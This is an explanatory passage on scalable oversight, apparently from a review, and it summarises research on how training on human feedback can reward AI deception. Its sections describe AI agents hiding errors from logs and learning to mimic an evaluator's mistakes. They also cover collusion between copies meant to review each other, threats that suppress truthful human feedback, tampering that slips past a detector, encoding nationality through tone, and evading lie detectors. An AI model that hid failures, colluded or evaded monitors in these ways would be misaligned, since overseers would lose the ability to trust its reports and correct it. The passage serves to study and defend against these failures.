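A standard algorithm treats the person's estimate for a log as the value of the events that produced it, as if the person had seen everything. If a failed installation leaves an empty log, the algorithm gives the failure whatever value the person gives an empty log. Training then makes the AI's work look as good as possible to the person, on average.

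This would do no harm if the person knew the AI's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, because the estimates would then be right on average. Lang and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic. In their model, the person's response to a given log stays the same when the AI's policy changes, as it does for the patch reviewer drawn as a chance node.

They define two ways for the resulting policy to go wrong, compared with the policy that is really best:

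- *Deceptive inflation* means that the person overestimates the AI's work by more on average, and the work looks better as a result.
- *Overjustification* means that the person underestimates the AI's work by less on average, but the work is really worse. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

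They prove that when events fully determine the log, at least one of these must occur whenever training prefers a policy that isn't the best. A policy's apparent value equals its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The policy that training prefers has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value, so its average overestimate must be larger or its average underestimate smaller.

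### Hiding errors and showing off

In the main example, an AI installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. It can let the log record any errors or add a command that discards them. Installing only the drivers is worth 1, and installing both is worth 11. A failed CUDA installation makes the total −4 if the log shows the error and, in the version used here, −5 if the AI hides it.

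A successful installation appears in the log either way. A hidden failure leaves a log that mentions only the drivers, as if the AI had stopped after installing them. The person's *suspicion* is the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see this log. At 50% suspicion, they value the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. At 90%, they value it at −4.4.

| Chance CUDA installs | What the AI does after the drivers | True value | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
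|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Tries CUDA, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Tries CUDA, logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Tries CUDA, hides errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When CUDA has a 50% chance of installing, the AI should try to install it and log any errors. But a person with 50% suspicion trains the AI to hide the errors, which is deceptive inflation. Hiding errors looks better than logging them whenever suspicion is below five sixths, because the person then prefers a silent log to a visible failure. At 90% suspicion, training produces the right policy.

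When CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the AI should stop after the drivers, but training never leads to this policy, however suspicious the overseer is. An AI that tries CUDA and hides errors leaves either the same log as one that stopped or a log showing success, so hiding errors always looks better on average than stopping. At 90% suspicion, training leads to a third policy, in which the AI makes an attempt that will probably fail and logs the error. The AI does worse work to show that it isn't hiding errors, which is called overjustification.

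Lang and colleagues' other example is about showing off. After installing Python, an AI can try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful installation is worth 5 more than stopping, and a failed one is worth 1 less. By default, the log records only failures. The AI can switch on detailed logging to prove that it succeeded, but the person dislikes reading the extra output, which lowers the value of a success by 1. If NumPy has a 50% chance of installing, default logging is worth 2 on average, detailed logging 1.5 and stopping 0.

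If the log doesn't mention NumPy, the person can't tell whether the AI installed it or stopped. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI installed it will value this log at 0.5. Default logging then has an apparent value of −0.25, so training selects detailed logging, which still appears to be worth 1.5. Someone who thinks the chance is 90% values the same log at 4.5, and training selects stopping after Python, leaving the person to believe that NumPy was probably installed. The selected behavior changes at 30%. Training never selects default logging, because at best it leaves the same log as stopping, and it can also produce a visible failure.

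Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training reward models on the choices of a simulated person. The AI's behaviour changed at the predicted level of suspicion in the CUDA example and in all but four settings of the NumPy example. This confirms the calculations but doesn't show how suspicious real people are.

### When the algorithm knows what the person believes

If the algorithm is given the beliefs the person would form after reading each log, it can search for values that explain the person's choices. Lang and colleagues prove that this search recovers the true values up to an added constant, which doesn't affect the best policy, and an *ambiguity*. The ambiguity is the set of changes to the values that leave all the person's estimates the same and could result from assigning rewards to individual states.

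The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A log that shows a successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI would have hidden an error. If the person thinks these two cases are equally likely, their choices show only that the two kinds of success are worth 11 on average. Both are actually worth 11, but the choices would be the same if a success were worth 21 when the AI would have hidden an error and 1 when it would have logged one. With those values and a 50% chance of success, hiding errors is worth 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8, and logging them is worth −1.5. The algorithm could therefore train the AI to hide errors even though it has an exact model of the person's beliefs.

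The NumPy example has no ambiguity. Two histories share a log, but the algorithm can infer the value of stopping from the person's other choices, because the same states occur in other histories. It can then calculate the value of a silent success, using how likely the person thinks each history is.

In simulations, accounting for the person's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases where the standard algorithm had failed. The exception was the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, where the AI still hid errors. When the chance of success was 10%, the AI found the best policy despite the ambiguity, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the person's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

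The model assumes that the AI can influence the log only by changing what happens. This excludes an AI that writes its own report, such as an AI investment manager that tells a client their savings are growing when they are shrinking. These results therefore don't cover assistants and debaters, whose job is to write reports.

### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that people judge work by its features, such as whether code is valid or has a security vulnerability, rather than by assigning probabilities to every possible sequence of events, which people don't usually do. The true value of a piece of work is the sum of its features' true strengths, each multiplied by how much the person cares about that feature. The person's rating uses the same weights but the strengths they *believe* the features have.

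An overseer may be unable to see what the AI knows because an observation is missing or because they can't understand it. For example, a person may misjudge a mathematical proof because a page is missing, or because they have every page but can't follow the argument. In either case, the strength they assign to the feature "correct" may differ from its true strength.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a reviewer rates four pieces of code and sees no vulnerability in any of them, although one has a vulnerability. The ratings therefore contain no information about how much the reviewer dislikes vulnerabilities. An algorithm could infer that the reviewer likes them and train an AI to produce more.

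Adding one piece of code with a vulnerability that the reviewer notices solves the problem. Suppose the reviewer rates valid code at 5 and otherwise identical code with an obvious vulnerability at −3. The vulnerability must then have a weight of −8, so the algorithm can correct the reviewer's rating of the code with the missed vulnerability from 5 to −3. The algorithm can therefore learn the right values from a reviewer who is sometimes wrong, as long as it knows when the reviewer is wrong.

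Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when the ratings it describes leave no ambiguity about the value of any work the AI could do. This holds if the features of every possible piece of work can be written as a weighted sum of the features the reviewer believed they saw in the rated examples.

The algorithm has to know about the vulnerability the reviewer missed. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by showing that a different belief model can replace the true one if it is complete and can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one can. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI system, which may include the features people care about. A model with more features is more likely to represent the reviewer's beliefs, but it may also leave more ambiguity. They report no experiments on this proposal, which would require access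 to what the AI system knows.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

A more direct approach is to train the AI to tell people what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named the problem of how to do this *eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021. Friedl and colleagues formalise it as training a capable AI that answers questions honestly, including questions about variables its developers can't observe.

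In their definitions, a variable is *observable* for a decision if it has an information link into that decision, and *latent* otherwise. For the drone's operator, the LiDAR points are observable and the size of an obstacle is latent. The size is latent for the AI too, but the AI is better at inferring it. A question about such a variable is hard to train on because the variable is latent for the person asking.

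An answer is *truthful* if it gives the variable's actual value. It is *honest* if it gives the value the AI considers most probable, given its subjective diagram and what it observes. Suppose an AI gives sunshine a probability of 60%, rain 20% and fog 20%. "Sunny" is the honest answer even if the day turns out foggy. If the AI says "foggy" because its developers expect fog, the answer is dishonest even if they are right.

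The referee who distrusts his linesmen has good information but a bad model. He is still honest when he wrongly disallows a goal, because he reports what he believes. A referee who trusts linesmen who are 99% accurate is also honest when he repeats one of their rare mistakes. His error comes from imperfect information, despite his good model. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under the conditions described below, honest and truthful answers become the same once an AI is capable enough and its observations suffice to determine the truth.

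Developers could try to train an AI to be honest by rewarding true answers. Even when uncertain, the AI would have an incentive to give its best guess, because that is the answer it considers most likely to be true. But developers can do this only for questions whose answers they can check.

### When the evaluator's mistakes are learnable

In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an AI predicts whether code is correct and a human engineer supplies the labels. The diagram below adds the code to their diagram as a separate node.

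```
(code) ....................> [AI's answer] ---> {reward}
  |                                                ^
  +---> (correctness) ---> (evaluator's answer) ---+
```

The diagram omits another arrow, from the code to the evaluator's answer. The reward is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. In the diagram, the evaluator observes whether the code is correct, perhaps because a complete set of tests exists. Without the arrow from correctness, the evaluator has to judge from the code alone.

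An *evaluation simulator* is an AI that gives the answer its evaluator would believe, whether or not the AI believes it. The evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if, for some question in training, the AI's best guess about the evaluator's answer differs from its best guess about the truth. An agent is *robustly capable* if it finds an optimal policy whenever the probabilities in its environment change. The first theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator.

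Suppose 90% of programs with a certain timing pattern are broken, but the engineer labels 80% of them "correct". An AI that recognises the pattern matches the engineer 80% of the time by answering "correct" and 20% of the time by answering "broken", so the optimal policy is to answer "correct". An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt implies that an agent this capable has learned an accurate model of its environment, so the AI answers "correct" even though its own model implies the program is probably broken.

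Unpredictable mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer mislabels a random 10% of programs, an AI that knows the truth still does best by reporting it, since the truth matches the label 90% of the time. A mistake the AI can learn to predict makes it dishonest only on the questions where that mistake occurs. On all other questions, the evaluation simulator gives the same answers as an honest AI.

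The AI's answer has no path to the evaluator's answer, as in imitative amplification, so the path criterion does not detect the problem. Dishonesty is still rewarded because the AI can predict the evaluator's answer without influencing it.

The proof requires a diagram with one decision and one utility, and it covers almost all such diagrams that meet two conditions. First, no single policy may be optimal under every possible set of probabilities, since otherwise the AI could do well without learning about its environment. Second, the AI's answer must not affect any other variable that affects the reward. Because the theorem describes perfectly optimal agents, it is best read as the limit that training approaches. A less capable AI might never learn the engineer's subtler mistakes.

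### When the feedback is perfect

Suppose instead that the engineer labels only easy programs and gets every one right. An honest AI, which says what it believes, and an evaluation simulator, which predicts the engineer's label, then give the same answers and earn the same reward throughout training. After training, someone asks about a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest AI says the program is broken, and the evaluation simulator says it is correct.

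This is the reasoning behind Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem. The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It also assumes that the training method is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable in training, meaning that as far as the developers know, it could produce any of them. Such a method may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Training on harder programs with correct labels would rule out some evaluation simulators, but the theorem still applies if even one kind of program would fool the engineer.

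The theorem establishes a possibility but not how likely it is. A real training process may favour honest agents or evaluation simulators for reasons unrelated to reward. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that can tell the two apart, for instance by using information from inside the model.

Several other assumptions limit both theorems. The developers and the AI must describe the world with the same variables, so that a question means the same thing to both. The AI must never be wrong about what it observes, and questions must be about the values of variables, which excludes others such as what causes what. Agents must also make the best possible use of their models, which excludes an overseer who has the necessary information but not enough time to think it through.

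The evaluator must also have a correct model of the world. Friedl and colleagues call this assumption overly optimistic and suggest that Foxabbott and colleagues' subjective diagrams could replace it. As they stand, the theorems attribute the evaluator's errors to what the evaluator can't observe. An evaluator like the suspicious referee would probably make more mistakes, and those mistakes would be easy to learn.

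### What debate and amplification might change

Friedl and colleagues don't mention debate or amplification in their theorems, so applying the theorems to these protocols is an inference. Both protocols give the evaluator's judgement more parents, such as an opponent's rebuttal in debate or the answer to an easier question in amplification. Better information could remove a learnable mistake. In the timing bug example, suppose a rebuttal led the engineer to label 70% of the programs broken instead of 20%. An AI trained to predict the engineer's label would then do best by answering "broken", which is also the honest answer.

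For a yes-or-no question, the evaluator therefore only has to be right more often than wrong, but this has to hold for every kind of case the AI can recognise. If the rebuttal helps with most timing bugs but the engineer still usually misses those involving three or more processes, the AI can learn to be dishonest about those and honest about the rest.

Imitative amplification deliberately trains an evaluation simulator, because it rewards the new system for matching the user's estimate. Its safety depends on the simulated user being informed enough to give true answers. If the answers to the subquestions leave the user with a predictable mistake, the new system will learn to reproduce that mistake even if it has the information to correct it.

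Debate doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem about learnable mistakes, because the debaters' statements affect the verdict, which affects their reward. But if developers use the AI's answers without a debate after training, as Irving and colleagues propose, they still don't know whether the AI has learned to give true answers or answers that would win a debate. The impossibility theorem's reasoning suggests that training can't distinguish the two if they coincide on every training question and differ elsewhere. With a better judge, they would differ on fewer questions.

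Adding parents to the evaluator's decision helps most when the evaluator lacks an observation. It can also help when the evaluator has an observation but can't interpret it, for instance if an assistant translates the LiDAR points into "there is a wall two metres ahead". It helps much less when the evaluator's model is wrong. The suspicious referee already has accurate reports and ignores them, and a judge who regards every objection as a trick will likewise ignore the debaters.

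The AI's written reasoning is another possible parent, and monitors already read it alongside the AI's actions. But in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

An assistant's report can help the overseer in the way a telescope helped Galle observe Neptune, but unlike the telescope's image, the report is a decision by an agent with its own reward. Whether it helps therefore depends on what that reward encourages the assistant to write.

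## Does an AI assistant remove the incentive to mislead the overseer?

An assistant can reduce how much a learning agent gains by misleading the overseer, but the incentive remains. In the diagram below, the learning agent (L) does some work, the assistant (A) studies it and advises the human overseer, and the overseer's feedback determines the learning agent's reward.

```
[work: L] ---------> (preferences) ---> (feedback) ---> {reward: L}
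    :                                       ^
    :......> [advice: A] -------------------+
```

The diagram omits the assistant's reward and the arrow from the work to the feedback. Unlike the reward modelling diagram, it has an arrow into the person's preferences. People have to look at the work before they can judge it, and what they see may change what they want.

The path criterion covers diagrams with one decision, so we assume the assistant is already trained and treat its advice as a chance node. Without the assistant, the path work → preferences → feedback → reward permits an instrumental control incentive on the preferences. Adding the assistant leaves that path in place, so the incentive is still possible. It also creates the path work → advice → feedback → reward, so the learning agent can earn reward by fooling the assistant as well as the person.

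*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves a similar result about intention. Under the paper's definition, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. The preferences and the advice both lie on such a path, so the graph can't rule out an intention to mislead either the person or the assistant.

### When the assistant misses a flaw

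The assistant can still change which policy is best. Suppose the patch reviewer gets an assistant that looks for bugs, and its warnings cut the approval rate of any flawed patch to 0.2. A plain patch is now approved with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and a polished one with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. The AI does best by sending plain patches, which are correct more often.

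Suppose the assistant misses a flawed polished patch with probability *s*, and the reviewer then approves it at the old rate of 0.7. Expected approval for a polished patch becomes 0.55 + 0.25*s*, which exceeds 0.62 when *s* is above 0.28.

| Chance that a flawed polished patch escapes | Approval, plain | Approval, polished | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.55 | Plain |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.60 | Plain |
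| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.675 | Polished |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.80 | Polished |

The graph is the same in every row, so the designer needs the value of *s* to know whether the assistant works. Measuring *s* before training can be misleading. If the AI knows ten ways to polish a patch, flaws in the polished patches might escape detection 15% of the time on average, but 40% of the time with the most effective method. In a test on a random sample, polished patches would earn 0.59, safely below plain ones, but training would find the most effective method, which earns 0.65.

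*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which this happened. The researchers trained agents to collect apples in a simulated 3D world that stored their scores as the distance between two blocks, so an agent could raise its score by moving the blocks. They trained a detector on examples of this, and it caught every case of tampering by an agent it had not seen before. They then trained a new agent with a penalty whenever the detector fired. This agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

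Language models later showed similar behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to respond to a failed booking tool by telling the user that the booking had succeeded, or by suggesting that the trip was a bad idea anyway. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved well with everyone else. Using other language models to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

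### Collusion

So far we have treated the assistant's behaviour as fixed. If the assistant is an agent with its own reward, it might get more reward by cooperating with the learning agent than by exposing that agent. Analysing this requires mechanism nodes, which *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adds to multi-agent diagrams.

Every ordinary node has an extra parent, its mechanism node, which sets how that node depends on its other parents. The mechanism for a decision is the agent's policy, and the mechanism for the reviewer's impression is the table of approval rates. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) explains that an arrow runs from another mechanism to an agent's policy exactly when the agent's best policy depends on that mechanism. In the patch example, an arrow runs from the assistant's mechanism to the AI's policy because changing *s* can switch the AI's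 best policy from plain to polished.

Suppose two copies of one model each write a flawed patch and review the other's. Each copy gets a reward of 2 if its own patch passes review and 1 if it reports the other's flaw.

| | Other copy stays silent | Other copy reports |
|---|---|---|
| This copy stays silent | 2 | 0 |
| This copy reports | 3 | 1 |

Each copy earns 1 more by reporting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to report. The overseer then hears about both flaws, although each copy earns 1 instead of the 2 it would have earned if both had stayed silent.

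This is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, a problem that MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) analyse in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. An agent that follows *causal decision theory* chooses the action with the best effects and treats its twin's action as fixed, so it reports. *Functional decision theory* instead chooses a policy for every instance of the same decision procedure. An agent that follows it treats its twin's policy as a consequence of its own, which adds an arrow between the mechanism nodes:

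```
(policy: copy 1) ---------> (policy: copy 2)
       |                           |
       v                           v
[report: copy 1]            [report: copy 2]
```

Each copy's reward depends on both reports. A policy of silence makes both copies silent and earns 2, while a policy of reporting earns 1, so the agent stays silent. The copies don't need to exchange messages or plan for the future to do this. A diagram without mechanism nodes would not show this, because it has no path from one copy's report to the other's.

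MacDermott and colleagues warn that agents meant to keep each other in check might collude against their overseers in this way. The argument assumes that agents reason about their policies, but doesn't show that training produces such agents. The agents don't have to be exact copies, though. An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, and with these payoffs it stays silent if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to make the same choice.

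A designer could change the rewards. If the bonus for reporting is above 2, both copies do better when both report, but a large bonus also encourages them to report flaws that don't exist. If their rewards are strictly opposed, as in debate, the copies gain nothing by colluding within a single game.

### Manipulating what another AI learns

The learning agent may also have an incentive to change the assistant's goals. In recursive reward modelling, both may learn from the same person, so the learning agent benefits if that person's ratings train a lenient assistant. It therefore has an incentive to influence even feedback that has no direct effect on its own reward.

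*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) illustrates the problem with two teams that make vaccines. Each team has a human and an AI, and the AI has to learn its human's preferences from what the humans say. As in the paperclip game, θ describes a human's preferences, here between two types of vaccine. Each AI can make 90 of one type or 50 of each. One team's AI can threaten to destroy all the vaccines. The other team's human then does best to give in and withhold truthful feedback, so their own AI never learns what they want.

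The proposed remedy is to give the AIs a *shared value prior*, the assumption that all humans want similar things. Suppose the AIs assume that the two values of θ differ by less than 1/18. If the humans prefer different types, one θ is above one half and the other below, so both must lie between 4/9 and 5/9. In that range, 50 of each type is worth more than 90 of either. The threatening AI can therefore learn what its own human wants by listening to the other human, but a threat would destroy this information.

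In a comment on Ward's (2022) informal summary of the work, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that this is temporary at best. Once the AI has learned all it can about its reward, the other human's feedback has no further value to it, and it can start manipulating. Shah was also wary of building in an assumption that may be false. Ward accepted both points and suggested keeping the AI uncertain for longer, for example by modelling preferences as changing over time.

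Ward also proves that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way it likes, and its choice doesn't depend on what the person wants, then the person's behaviour, including their feedback, is no evidence of their preferences. An observer who can't tell whether manipulation is happening faces a similar problem.

### Learning preferences without influencing them

An assistant leaves the paths in place, so some designers have tried to remove them. Everitt and Hutter propose countering feedback tampering with *uninfluenceable learning*, in which the agent can't change which reward function it expects to learn. They describe two versions.

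*Direct learning* cuts the arrow from feedback to reward and rewards the agent according to the person's actual preferences, as in the paperclip game. Everitt and Hutter show that the agent's only reason to influence feedback is then to make it more informative, provided that three assumptions hold:

- Feedback affects the world only through the agent. Review comments that other programmers read and act on would violate this.
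- Feedback carries information about preferences but not about how the world works. A reviewer who writes "this crashes on Windows" provides both.
- Rewards don't depend on the feedback itself.

As in that game, the designer also has to specify how feedback reflects preferences. Designers often assume that people act roughly rationally, but this doesn't describe feedback the agent has already corrupted. If the specification is wrong, the agent may treat a genuine correction as uninformative.

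*Counterfactual* learning avoids that specification by rewarding the agent according to the reward function that the person's feedback *would* have produced if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the rocks-and-diamonds example, the safe policy might be to walk to the expert and stay there. An agent that visits the fool instead gains nothing, because its reward still depends on the report the expert would have given. This removes the path from the agent's actual actions through feedback to reward.

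The designer has to choose the safe policy, and the agent has to predict how the person would have responded to it. The agent can do this if people form and give feedback in the same way whether it follows the safe policy or its own. However, the agent may ignore a correction the person would not have made under the safe policy, such as a complaint about something the agent broke. Everitt and Hutter work through both designs in small grid worlds and leave larger experiments to future work.

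### Penalising influence or ignoring it

An *impact penalty* reduces the agent's reward when the person's preferences move away from a baseline, such as what they would have been without the agent. The penalty adds an arrow from the preferences to the reward without removing any path, which gives the agent a new reason to control the preferences. If a listener would have kept playing only jazz, a penalised music recommender loses reward when the listener discovers opera, so it has an incentive to hide opera.

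The designer needs a model of how preferences change and a standard for which changes are acceptable. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) estimates from data how a recommender would shift its users' preferences, and penalises departures from a set of "safe shifts". In simulations, penalised recommenders stayed much closer to the safe shifts than unpenalised ones did. But the method relies on a designer's model of how preferences lead to choices, which researchers can check only against behaviour.

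A *path-specific objective* makes the agent ignore its influence on preferences rather than avoid it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. Their agent evaluates each action as if the delicate part would develop in some default way regardless of what the agent did. This cuts every path from the action to the delicate part in the reward calculation, but the agent can still affect that part in practice.

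In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent gets a reward of 10 for taking the short path and 1 for taking the long one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. If the person's position is treated as the delicate part of the state, the agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay where they are, so pushing appears useless and it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to changes it didn't seek.

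The designer has to identify the delicate part and predict how it would develop by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how that part usually changes, or assuming it stays the same. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't in general determine the effect along selected paths, so the designer needs further assumptions or a simulator.

The delicate part also has to be *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues tested a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

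If the designer treats the patch reviewer's whole impression as delicate, this method removes every path from the patch to approval, and the AI has no reason to write good code. The designer should instead cut only the direct arrow from patch to impression and keep the path through correctness. With the plain patch as the default, a polished patch would then score 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, against 0.65 for a plain one, so the AI would send plain patches.

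Calculating those scores requires knowing how the reviewer would judge the same code without the polish. One way to find out is to strip the formatting and explanation from every patch before the reviewer sees it. This works for the kinds of polish a designer has thought of, but it would miss others, such as a misleading variable name.

### Scoring an action the agent did not take

Decoupled approval, the main proposal by Uesato and colleagues, separates the action that might corrupt feedback from the action that the feedback is about. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the overseer about the other, and trains only on the overseer's answer.

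Suppose the agent can either work or tamper. The overseer scores working at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the system records at that step. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10. Under decoupled approval, an agent that tampers half the time adds an average of 5 to the recorded scores for both actions. The recorded score then averages 6 when the overseer is asked about working and 5 when asked about tampering, so training favours working.

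In the diagram, the action the agent carries out can still affect the recorded score, but it no longer determines which action gets the credit. Imitative amplification protects its labels in a similar way, by having the person answer before seeing the AI's answer.

The proof assumes that tampering changes the score by the same amount whichever action the question is about. This is true of an agent that adds points to a counter, but not of one that changes the overseer's opinions. If seeing polished patches convinces a reviewer that polish is a sign of quality, scores rise for questions about polished patches in particular, and training reinforces writing such patches. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption violate the assumption. The overseer must also understand the task well enough to know which actions are good in the long run.

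In the apple-collecting world, the approval came from a neural network that had learned from the true rewards and paid no attention to tampering.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with the tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
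| True rewards that tampering could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval methods in the table used policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly. With Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from optimising approval one step at a time rather than from decoupling. Agents trained this way no longer went out of their way to create chances to tamper, although without decoupling they still tampered when they came across a chance.

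### Approval without outcomes

*MONA* also trains the agent one step at a time, which cuts the paths from an action through later states to later rewards. The overseer judges each action before seeing its outcome, so they have to recognise useful steps but don't have to recognise a harmful plan.

In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which a poor program could pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held out. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, although both methods used the same reward at each step.

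In another experiment, a model first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the correct decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

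The protection failed when approval depended on later outcomes. A frozen model made the loan decision from each summary, and the result served as approval for the summary. The learning agent soon found a tone that influenced the frozen model, and nationality affected the decisions again. An assistant that predicts outcomes could cause the same problem. *MONA* gives the example of an overseer who consults a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the predicted reward was high.

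The designer therefore has to keep real outcomes from influencing the approval and divide the task into steps that the overseer can evaluate. This may rule out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and it doesn't prevent deception that fits within one step. The polished patch is a single action that gets immediate approval, so MONA would train the AI to send it, just as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

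The experiments also leave open how good a learned overseer has to be. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied a grid world where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. The agent can cheat by blocking a camera and earning reward for two boxes. In the original project's released results, it cheated in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary training and in none under MONA with perfect approval. Heath replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained on examples. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have been too incompetent to cheat.

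### Reading the AI's internals

The overseer could also look at the AI's internal computations. A tool might detect that the AI represents its own answer as false, and the person could then reject an answer that looks convincing. This gives the feedback a parent that the AI's outward behaviour may not reveal:

```
[internals] ---> (behaviour) ------> (feedback) ---> {reward}
     |                                   ^
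     +---------> (interpretation) -------+
```

The diagram treats the internals as the decision because training changes them. If the person rewarded different behaviour, training would produce different internals, so an arrow runs from the mechanism of the feedback to the mechanism of the internals. How the internals produce behaviour stays fixed. But the path internals → interpretation → feedback → reward now permits an instrumental control incentive on the interpretation. Training can reward either internals that contain no deception or internals whose deception the tool can't read.

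Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether training with a lie detector makes a model honest or teaches it to evade the detector. They trained the detector on a language model's internal activations, using a small set of answers labelled as true or deceptive. The detector then helped simulated labellers who preferred lies they didn't notice. The reward was 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a true answer and −1 for a detected lie. If the detector catches a fraction *d* of lies, the average reward for lying is 2 − 3*d*, which is higher than the reward for honesty only when *d* is below one third. But a model that finds a kind of lie the detector always misses gets 2 each time it tells one.

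The detector used activations from the original model rather than the model being trained. The model being trained could therefore evade the detector by changing its outputs, but not by disguising its own activations, so the experiment tests only part of the path in the diagram.

Some models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model tries out its own answers, evaded the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. GRPO produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies, or when a strong enough penalty kept the model close to an honest starting point. Deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers and so gives a model less opportunity to discover lies that the detector misses. However, Cundy and Gleave note that methods that let a model explore generally perform better, so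 developers have a reason to choose training that makes evasion more likely.

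## How well do real judges meet these assumptions?

Whether training produces honesty or evasion depends on how often the overseer recognises a false claim, and the diagrams don't specify this rate. Since 2022, researchers have tried to measure it with people and AI systems as judges, mostly in debates.

### Debate and consultancy, 2022 to 2024

In an early test, Parrish and colleagues (2022) held debates of one or two turns about hard reading comprehension questions, and the judges' accuracy didn't significantly improve. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates. Their judges answered questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. Two debaters who had read the story argued in front of the judge, one for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and both could quote short passages. As with the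 pixels in the digit experiment, debaters could choose misleading quotations but couldn't fake them, because the software marked genuine ones. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to a single expert who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the wrongly decided debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation that a better debater might have found. In 52% of the wrongly decided consultancies, the expert had obscured the relevant evidence, which a better liar would do more often. But when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage. Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might not yet argue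 or deceive well enough to show one.

In 2024 Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again with judges who couldn't see the story. Debates between stronger models helped both human judges and weaker AI judges, but stronger consultants made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more often.

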